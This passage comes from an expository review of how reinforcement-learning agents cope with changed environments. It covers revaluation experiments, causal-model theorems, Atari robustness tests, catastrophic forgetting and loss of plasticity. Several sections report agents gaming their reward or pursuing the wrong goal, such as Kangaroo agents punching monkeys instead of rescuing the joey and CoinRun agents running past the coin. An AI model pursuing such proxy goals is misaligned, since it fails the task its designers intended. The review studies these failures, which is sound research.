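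Suppose the two routes end in separate boxes, G1 for the short route and G2 for the long one, each worth 1. For the short option at the fork, the successor representation holds 1 for square A and 0.9 for G1. For the long option, it holds 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for B, C and D, and 0.729 for G2. An experimenter now puts the agent at A and lets it discover either that G1 is worth only 0.5 or that a wall blocks the way to G1. The agent hasn't walked from the fork to A since then, so it has to infer how the change affects its choice at the fork.

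| Controller | What it stores | Short option at F if G1 falls to 0.5 | Short option at F if the passage closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | a value for each action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Successor representation | predicted visits, and the reward of each place | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Model-based | where each move leads, and the reward of each place | 0.45 | 0 |

The long option is worth 0.729, so the agent should switch in both cases. The model-free controller doesn't switch in either. The successor representation switches when the reward changes, because it stores rewards separately from predicted visits, but after the closure it still predicts a visit to G1. Only the model-based controller, which works out each route again from the individual moves, switches in both cases.

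A change of reward can also make the successor representation fail, because its predictions are based on the agent's old behavior. Suppose B had a side exit to a box worth 0.2, which the agent always passed by. If the reward in the box rises to 5, the long option becomes worth 4.5. But the stored predictions include no visits to the box, so the successor representation still values the long option at 0.729, and the agent takes the short one.

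Flexibility requires more computation. The model-free controller looks up two numbers at the fork, while a full planner follows every sequence of moves it considers. With three options at each step, there are almost 60,000 possible sequences of ten moves. A planner can also fail when its model is wrong, as Dyna-Q did when it missed the shortcut.

### Revaluation in people and rats

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how psychologists have run the experiment in the table on people. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by its own reward, say 10 points for one and 1 for the other. They then see only the second half of each sequence, altered in one of two ways. In reward revaluation, the experimenters swap the two rewards. In transition revaluation, they swap the final images, and each image keeps its old reward. Finally, participants say which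 of the two starting images they prefer. Both changes reverse the correct answer, and participants can work it out only by combining what they saw in the two phases, because they haven't seen the starting images since the change.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that people revised their preferences more when rewards changed than when transitions changed. A purely model-free learner would not have revised its preferences in either case, and a perfect planner would have revised them equally in both. The pattern resembles what the successor representation predicts, but that representation alone can't explain why people still adjusted somewhat when transitions changed. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favoured a mixture of stored predictions and planning.

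The same imbalance could arise in a planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a revaluation task and simulated such a planner as an alternative to the successor representation. The planner's learning rate was 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After three encounters with a change, it would have corrected its estimate of a reward almost completely but its estimate of a transition by only about two thirds. Weak transition revaluation alone is therefore poor evidence that a learner stores predictions of the states it will visit.

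People also vary how much they plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) gave 140 students a game with two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the rewards on both planets drifted slowly. A planner that finds treasure on the red planet will favour the red-bound ship in both pairs, while a model-free learner will favour only the ship it has just taken. For 125 trials, the pair changed from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group and 20% of the time for the other. Both groups then played 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time.

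To measure planning, Held and colleagues fitted each student's choices with a weighted average of the two kinds of value:

$$Q_{\text{net}}=w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

Students who had practised with frequent alternation had a higher $w$ in the test, by 0.4 standard deviations. In simulations, $w$ correlated weakly with earnings when the pairs alternated (0.17) and not measurably when they repeated (0.04), so planning brought little benefit even with alternation. Acting from stored values therefore doesn't show that a person is unable to plan, since planning may not have been worth the effort.

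For animals, Schilling and colleagues rely on *Model-based reinforcement learning under concurrent schedules of reinforcement in rodents* (Huh, Jo and colleagues, 2009), in which rats chose freely between two targets in two tasks. In one task, the chance of reward at the unchosen target stayed the same, while in the other it rose with the time since the rat's last visit. For example, if an empty target had a 20% chance of filling on each trial and then stayed full, the chance that a reward was waiting after five trials away would be $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. A simple model-free learner would not account for this increase, because it updates a target's value only when it visits that target.

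In the second task, but not the first, the rats became more likely to return to a target the longer they had stayed away from it. A model-based algorithm explained their choices in the second task better than a simple model-free one. Schilling and colleagues cite the result as an example of animals handling a changing environment, but the rule in the second task never changed. The reward probabilities rose in a regular way that the rats could learn through practice, and a model-free learner that counted the trials since its last visit to a target could learn the same behaviour. The study shows that rats use more than simple stored values, but it does not show that they cope with a rule they have never met.

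### A theorem about causal models

The maze suggests that an agent has to know how its world works in order to cope with many different changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. A shift is an outside intervention that alters the value of a variable, for example by fixing it or adding to it. Shifts can also come in mixtures, where one of several interventions happens by chance. The theorem concerns an agent that satisfies

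$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for every shift }\sigma\text{ in the set}$$

Here $U$ is the utility, or payoff, $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy under the shift $\sigma$, and $\pi^{*}_\sigma$ is the best policy for that shift. The agent's regret never exceeds $\delta$. If the set contains all mixtures of such interventions on all the variables, anyone who knows the agent's policies can work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model's errors shrink as $\delta$ does, and the model is exact when $\delta=0$. Conversely, an agent with a good approximate model can find policies with low regret.

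A betting game shows how an observer can infer an agent's model from its behaviour. The agent bets on whether a hidden light is on, and wins 1 if it is right. Left alone, the light is on with probability $p$, which the observer doesn't know. The observer announces that someone will force the light off with probability $q$, then raises $q$ until the agent changes its bet from "on" to "off". An optimal agent changes when $(1-q)\,p=0.5$, so if it changes at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.8. If fixing another variable, such as a switch, moves this point, that variable influences the light. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might change early or late, so the observer's estimate of $p$ could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

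The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the best policy depends on the state of the environment, so the theorem doesn't apply when one behaviour is always best, as with a walking policy that is robust because one gait suits every surface. The second is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its payoff. A diagnosis or a bet can meet this condition, but the maze can't, because each move determines where the agent will be next. Markov decision processes in general don't meet it either, and therefore neither does most of reinforcement learning.

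Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this second restriction by proving a corresponding result for agents whose actions affect the environment. They applied it to sequences of decisions in which the agent observes only part of the state. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate reward without learning the transition probabilities.

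Even with these extensions, the theorem implies little about how quickly an agent adapts. Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows which shift has occurred, like a doctor who moves to a ward knowing that every patient there has had a certain drug. This assumption makes their result stronger, since any knowledge an agent needs when it is told about the shift is also needed when it isn't. But it leaves out the time needed to notice an unannounced change, which is much of the recovery time in practice. The theorem also excludes changes to the payoff.

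"Learned a causal model" means that the policies for all the shifts, taken together, contain the same information as the model. It doesn't mean that the agent plans, or that a separate part of its network contains a map. An agent that copes with only a few shifts may have learned only fragments of the model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the model, and training can't do so if the data aren't enough to distinguish cause from effect.

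### World models that do not carry over

Agents that explicitly learn a model can still learn one that is useless elsewhere. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and a neural-network method called TD-MPC, in one room of a simulated four-room building. They then measured how well the models predicted the result of a single move in the other rooms, with no further learning. Moving and turning had the same effects in every room, and only the location and layout differed, so what the agents had learned should have carried over.

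Both models made larger errors in the new rooms when the agents observed their coordinates and direction, especially at positions far outside the range of the training room. The errors stayed much closer to the training level when the agents observed their distances to nearby obstacles, and fell in between when they observed both. A model can learn that moving right from column 3 leads to column 4 without learning that moving right adds one to the column number. Such a model has no basis for a prediction at column 13.

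Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that distances to obstacles are a favourable choice for this test, because they don't change when a whole room moves. TD-MPC also builds its own internal description of what it observes, but this didn't reliably remove the dependence on location. The experiment measured prediction errors, not lost reward, and a planner can sometimes succeed with a poor model. Still, the result limits the advantage of model-based control in the earlier table, which was based on the assumption that the model remained correct everywhere except at the change.

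Giving a model the causal structure in advance helps only in some conditions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested models of several interacting agents in seven altered environments. When the models could observe everything and had matched training data, one with the correct causal graph predicted unfamiliar conditions no better than one without it. The graph helped when the models saw only part of the scene, and when the layout changed. The study found it practically intractable to learn a robust causal model from a limited number of interventions using low-level distance sensors, whose readings are strongly correlated. Mesbah and Wu had good results with distance readings, but their models had to predict only a single agent's next move.

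In 2019, Schilling and colleagues doubted model-based learning because they expected that a single model of the whole environment would take too long to learn and would cover too much variability. The errors in the new rooms fit part of that concern, since the models had learned details of one room along with the general effects of moving. But changing the observations removed most of the problem, without the division into modules that Schilling and colleagues favoured.

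## Policies that rely on the wrong cues

In the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle on the other side follows the ball's height. A policy that lines up its paddle with the opponent's therefore makes almost the same moves as one that follows the ball, and earns almost the same reward. The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason that action is right.

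Suppose a policy aims at a weighted average of the two heights:

$$\text{aim}=w\cdot\text{opponent's paddle}+(1-w)\cdot\text{ball}$$

As long as the two heights match, every value of $w$ gives the same aim and so earns the same reward. Training settles on some $w$ for other reasons, such as which object the network detects more easily. If the opponent's paddle then stops at height 20 while the ball arrives at height 80, a policy with $w=0$ aims at 80 and returns the ball. With $w=0.5$ it aims at 50, and with $w=1$ at 20. If the policy's paddle reaches 8 units either side of its centre, it misses whenever $w$ is above about 0.13.

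Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that real agents do rely on the opponent's paddle. They trained agents on 20 million frames of ordinary Pong, then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. An agent that had scored well could no longer even catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, had not exposed this problem because they do not show how the network uses each object. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player.

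The same researchers built an agent that first lists the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance from its paddle to the ball. It then chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Someone who sees the opponent's paddle in those questions can remove it from the agent's inputs, which corrected the problem in Pong. However, that person must already know which cue is wrong.

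### The HackAtari study

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether such failures are common. Their software, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the player. Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier or keep its difficulty the same, because added difficulty could itself explain why an agent does worse.

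They tested six kinds of agent that see only the screen. Four of them (DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) estimate the values of actions, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) and IMPALA adjust a policy directly. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of one original game, or more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. It then played 30 episodes of the original and of each changed version with its weights frozen. The test covered 17 games, but C51 was available for only 12. The main text reports 30 changed versions, but the appendix lists 32.

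To compare games with different scales, they computed a performance change:

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

$M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play in the same version. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21, and random play gets about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, so its lead over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so its lead shrank from 29.6 points to 26.6, a change of −10%.

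Every kind of agent performed worse over the whole set. IMPALA's performance declined least among the agents that see only the screen, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The table shows scores for six of those games, first in the original and then in the changed version.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent's paddle stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
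| Breakout: ball and paddle turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The study also tested object-centred agents, which receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture and generally lost less performance. The decision-tree agents lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. In Pong with the lazy enemy, the score of an agent that saw only the outlines of objects fell from 18 to 12, while ordinary PPO's fell to −15. Changes of colour hardly affected the object-centred agents, as expected, since their input largely leaves colour out. Most gameplay changes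 still caused them large losses.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but the failures in the table probably have several causes. The Pong result fits a shortcut well, because hiding the opponent had already exposed the same dependence. In Breakout the rules stayed the same. PPO sees the screen in shades of grey, so a red ball has a different brightness, and the network may simply have stopped recognising it. (When all the blocks turned red instead, PPO scored 413.)

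In Kangaroo, the failure comes more from a reward that never required the intended task than from how the agents interpreted the screen. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys, and the agents learned to punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. This policy was excellent by the reward they trained on, since PPO scored more than four times as much as a professional human tester. Removing the monkeys took away this source of points.

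### The comparison with people

For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform. Each person practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text also gives a figure of 134 without explaining it.

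People had some advantages over the agents. They could learn during the 15-minute final test, while the agents' weights were frozen. They also always played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, and beginners improve quickly. No control group spent the last 15 minutes on the original game, so it is unclear how much people would have improved anyway. Fatigue may have lowered their scores, and the researchers suspect it did in Ms. Pac-Man. Some people may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped."

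Scores from the first minute of the changed game would help separate what people already understood from what they learned while playing it. If most of the gain came from learning in the changed game, the result would no longer show that people had learned the right rule from the original. It would still show fast adaptation, because 15 minutes is about 54,000 frames, a tiny fraction of what the agents trained on. People also bring knowledge of roads, ladders and falling objects from outside the game.

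The performance change can also mislead about who plays better. In Pong, people's average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which counts as a 55% improvement, but they lost heavily both times. After its collapse, PPO scored about the same as people, within the margins of error, and IMPALA scored far higher. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still had seven times as many points as people did. Averaged over the games, IMPALA still outscored professional testers in the changed versions, although the testers' scores came from the original games.

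Scoring can also differ between the original and changed versions of a game. In Asterix, random play scored 219 in the original and 2,063 in the changed version, while IMPALA's score went from 3,543 to 240,218. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but this counts as a loss under the formula because random play improved from 63 to 90.

The comparison with people therefore cannot support the claim in the paper's title, but the agents' failures do not depend on that comparison. After more than 900 hours of crossing a busy road, DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored zero once the traffic had stopped. In another version of Freeway, which stopped the cars at the edge of the screen, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. A policy that had learned the general task of crossing without touching a car should have managed both versions.

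### More varied training

In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues moved the paddle in Breakout slightly upwards and found that a deep reinforcement-learning agent lost most of its skill. One response was to train agents on many versions of a game. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. Agents trained on thousands of these levels still did worse on new ones. Procgen extended the test to 16 games.

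Training on varied levels also fails to remove a shortcut that works in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere in a 2022 study, agents often ran past it to the end. The platforms and obstacles had varied during training, but going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward.

Agents may still learn the wrong goal when only a few training levels separate it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies how often such levels occur. In one of its tasks, the cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. If it is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner loses only about 1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. Domain randomization, which draws levels at their natural rate, left agents pursuing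 the wrong goal when the separating levels were this rare.

The alternative is to favour training levels in which the agent's regret is high. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a great deal when it isn't, so the method selects more of the levels that reveal the mistake. If their share rose from 1% to 50%, an agent using the shortcut would lose half the reward. In the cheese task, all the regret-based methods trained agents to pursue the true goal when only 1% of the available levels were revealing, and some succeeded with fewer. These methods can't help when there are no revealing levels to select, as in CoinRun, where the coin was always in the same place during training.

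Newer software has made the problem easier to study. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor and a few lines of code can change the rules. They trained PPO on 15 unmodified games and tested it on modified versions. PPO did worse on most of the modifications, including some that made the game simpler or gave the same objects new pictures. They suggest randomizing the games during training but did not test this, and PPO dates from 2017, so their result is weak evidence about the best methods of 2026. They also warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score on those does not necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong thing.

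Training longer on the same levels does not replace training on more varied ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and compared its scores with random play on the same levels. In Heist, where the player needs keys to reach a gem, the agent scored 2.9 on new levels after 8 million steps, no better than random play at 3.2. After 25 million steps, its score on the training levels rose to 6.9, compared with 3.5 for random play, but its score on new levels did not change.

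### A fully visible task can be partly hidden

A network could avoid every shortcut and still do badly in a new environment, because a limited set of training examples leaves some things about that environment uncertain. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right place. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map works better than looking through the windows. If it then misreads a fifth of the maps in new zoos, it succeeds only 80% of the time, less often than if it had looked through the windows.

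The map in the robot's camera view shows the location, but the robot's training did not determine how to read this particular map, so in practice the location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. They call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge.

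Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent experienced in training. Many environments $\mathcal{M}$ are consistent with it, each with a probability $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$. A test episode then works as if someone drew one of these environments at random and placed the agent in it without revealing which. If the probabilities are right, the expected return in the test is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

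where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Ordinary training looks for the best policy in the environments it has seen, and that policy can be a poor choice for the average.

An example adapted from their proofs has two equally likely worlds and two levers. The first lever gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and the second does the reverse. In each world, the best policy is to always pull the lever with the positive reward. An agent that has no memory and doesn't know which world it is in would lose 0.5 per pull on average with either lever, so it should pull neither, even though that isn't the best policy in either world. With memory, it could pull one lever once, see the reward, and choose correctly from then on.

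Pong is an easier case than the zoo because a policy that follows the ball does well whether or not the opponent's paddle moves. The agent doesn't need to find out which version it is in, and training only has to produce that policy instead of the shortcut. In the zoo, better training on the same few maps would not remove the uncertainty about new ones.

### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues turned this argument into an experiment. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture until it guesses right, which ends the episode.

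Take three categories, and suppose that for a new picture the agent's training justifies beliefs of 60%, 30% and 10%. A policy that always gives its best guess is right at once in 60% of cases. In the other 40% it repeats the same wrong answer for ever, because the picture hasn't changed and the policy takes nothing else into account. A policy that eliminates wrong guesses needs one guess in 60% of cases, two in 30% and three in 10%:

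$$0.6\times 1+0.3\times 2+0.1\times 3=1.5$$

A policy without memory can't rule out categories it has already tried, but it can avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. If it picks category $i$ with probability $q_i$, it needs $1/q_i$ guesses on average when $i$ is correct. With beliefs $p_i$, the overall average is $\sum_i p_i/q_i$. This sum is smallest when $p_i/q_i^2$ is the same for every category, which makes $q_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. For the three beliefs above, the best guessing probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 19%.

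| Policy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the best guess | no finite average: stuck in 40% of cases |
| Random, all categories equally likely | 3 |
| Random, in proportion to the beliefs | 3 |
| Random, in proportion to the square roots of the beliefs | 2.7 |
| Best guess first, then random among all three | 2.2 |
| Elimination | 1.5 |

Guessing categories in proportion to the beliefs is no better than ignoring the beliefs, because it saves time when the correct category is a likely one but wastes as much when it is an unlikely one.

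Training does not teach the agent to eliminate wrong guesses. Once it has learned the training pictures, its first guess on them is always right, so what it would do after a wrong guess no longer affects its reward. Training left the weight $w$ in Pong uncorrected for the same reason. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures from ten categories and allowed up to 20 guesses. On new pictures it did worse than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and worse than one that used elimination, although all three performed equally well on the training pictures. With the same limit, a policy that keeps repeating its first guess in the three-category example would make 8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.5 for elimination.

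A similar effect may occur in Procgen. A tester can either draw a trained PPO policy's actions at random from its probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, Keshari found that the same networks scored 5.9 on new levels with random draws and 0.6 with the most likely action, while completely random play scored 1.2. The policy that always takes the most likely action may be repeating a move that leads nowhere, like the player who never changes a wrong guess, but Keshari did not test this cause separately. Several buttons in Miner have the same effect, so the most likely button may not belong to the most likely move. This does not explain the low score, because choosing the most likely move still scored below completely random play. In Fruitbot, however, the most likely action scored higher than random draws, at 25.8 against 22.9.

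Adding randomness everywhere is therefore a crude remedy, because the agent should act decisively where its training shows which action is best and hedge only where it doesn't. A general bonus for random behaviour encourages hedging in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues tried to estimate the uncertainty with a method they call LEEP. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours, so where they disagree it spreads probability across their preferred actions.

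After training on 200 levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. But LEEP's guarantees concern policies without memory. Such policies can spread their attempts over several routes, but they can't rule out a route that has failed, because that requires remembering what they have already tried.

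## Why further training does not always restore performance

The agents that failed in the altered Atari games had frozen weights, but letting an agent keep learning can also fail, even when the agent stores its values in a table. De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, moved the goal in a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. An ordinary Q-learning agent, whose random exploration had faded by then, took about 256 episodes to recover from the first move. It didn't recover from either of the next two before the goal moved again. Another version restarted exploration when its total reward shifted and learned faster when its predictions were badly wrong. It recovered from the three moves in about 136, 175 and 168 episodes.

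The detector can miss a change in the environment if the rewards that follow stay within the range the agent has already seen. This happened in a simulation of traffic lights when traffic fell.

In neural networks, learning something new can also destroy an old skill, stored experience can become misleading, and long training can make the network worse at learning.

### Forgetting and outdated data

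Training a network on one situation can shift its values for another, because it uses the same weights for both. Suppose the score for turning left is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the agent observes $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$ in room A and $(1, 0)$ in room B. To raise the score in room B by 1, training must raise $w_1$ by 1, which also raises the score in room A by 1, even though room A has not changed. Enough training in B can ruin the agent's behaviour in A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

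To detect it, they test the agent again on the old task. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, use the measure

$$B(k,i)=S(d_i;k)-S(d_i;i)$$

where $S(d_i;k)$ is the success rate on the $i$-th set of tasks after training phase $k$. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at the end of phase 1 and 30% of the time on the same tasks after phase 5, then $B(5,1)=-0.6$.

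*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes several ways to protect old skills during further training. Engineers can penalise large changes to the weights, confine new learning to part of the network, or mix old experience with new. The first two limit what new experience can change, so they can also slow adaptation.

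Replay (mixing old experience into training) keeps training the agent on outdated data after the rules change. If an agent stores its last million steps and samples from them at random, then 10,000 steps after the change, 99% of its training data was still recorded under the old rules. Prediction errors should then stay high on the newest steps but low across the stored data as a whole. The simplest fix is to discard everything recorded before the change, but then the agent has no old data to protect it from forgetting.

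*SingularClip* (2026) points out that the training algorithm can also carry outdated information. The widely used optimizer Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the second average responds much more slowly than the first. If gradients have been 0.01 for a long time and the next one is 1, the next update is about 3.3 times the usual size. If both averages use a decay of 0.99, it is about 0.2 times the usual size.

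### Loss of plasticity

A network that has lost plasticity learns new tasks poorly, whereas one that has only forgotten a task may still be able to relearn it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, such as cats and houses, then repeated this with thousands of other pairs in sequence. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder on average. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

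In another test, they trained a network on image classes added five at a time until there were 100. Accuracy falls as classes accumulate, so they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate up to about 40 classes, but 5% less accurate at 100.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, which helps explain why the problem had attracted little attention. The collapse involves both failures, since the agent forgot a good policy and then could not relearn it.

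Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights, because nothing else in the learner differs between early and late tasks. A common type of hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. The researchers counted a unit as dead if it output zero for all of 2,000 sample images. In a digit-recognition test with 800 successive rearrangements of the pixels, up to 25% of units died at one learning rate.

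The average size of the weights also grew, which often slows learning, and the units became more alike. The researchers measured this loss of variety with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent signals in a layer. Two equally strong signals count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. These symptoms don't fully explain plasticity loss, because dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

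A network can also overfit to its early experience. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found that many reinforcement-learning agents do better if engineers occasionally reset the network to random weights but keep the stored experience. The old networks had become worse than new ones at learning from the same data. Comparing a network with a fresh one on the same data is therefore the most direct test for lost plasticity, whatever its cause.

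### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy resets a few units at a time instead of the whole network. After each ordinary weight update, continual backpropagation updates a score for the usefulness of every hidden unit:

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6 to the sum at that step. A unit with an output of 0.1 and two outgoing weights of 1 contributes 0.2. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its score decays towards zero.

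The algorithm resets only units above a minimum age, which was 1,000 updates in the 100-class test. At each update, it multiplies the number of these units by a small fraction and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes one, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score and subtracts one from the counter. With 512 units and a fraction of one in 100,000, it resets a unit about once every 200 updates.

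The reset unit gets new random incoming weights, like those at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it contributes nothing to the network's output. As long as it is active for some inputs, gradient descent can change its outgoing weights straight away. Its score also starts at zero because its outgoing weights are zero, so without the minimum age, the algorithm would reset it again before it had time to become useful.

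The method maintains a supply of varied, responsive units and leaves the most useful ones alone. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that the method also separates units that have become duplicates. In the 100-class test, it eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the 5,000th pair of objects, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a fresh network, so earlier learning still helped. On the ant, it largely maintained performance across the friction changes, but only when combined with a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, its results depended heavily on the settings. The method does not prevent forgetting, because it scores units only by their usefulness for current data.

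### What later work changed

Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling repeated both image tests in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) and confirmed that ordinary training loses plasticity and that continual backpropagation helps. But in the 100-class test, a penalty that pulls weights back towards their initial values did better than continual backpropagation, without resetting any units.

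Their own method controls each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is active. After each batch of data, the method adds 0.001 to a unit's input if the unit was active for less than about half of the batch, and subtracts 0.001 if it was active for more. This beat continual backpropagation in both image tests. In an Atari-playing agent, it did better in five of six games and tied in the other. The adjustment uses neither gradients nor randomness, so random resets are one way to preserve plasticity but aren't required.

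Firing rates also reveal a fault that a count of dead units misses. A unit that is active for every input only passes on its weighted sum, so it adds nothing that a linear network couldn't do. Robine and colleagues found no consistent link between large weights and lost plasticity. In the 100-class test, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights, because the standard penalty on weights kept shrinking those that no longer received gradients. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews cases in which inactive units, weight size and rank are each misleading, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

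How much plasticity a network loses depends partly on how suddenly tasks change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on images with random labels and repeatedly replaced the labels. With abrupt replacement, the network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect. But some changes, such as a broken leg, are abrupt, and gradual change does not always prevent plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues had also found it on a slowly changing problem, though with a network of only five hidden units.

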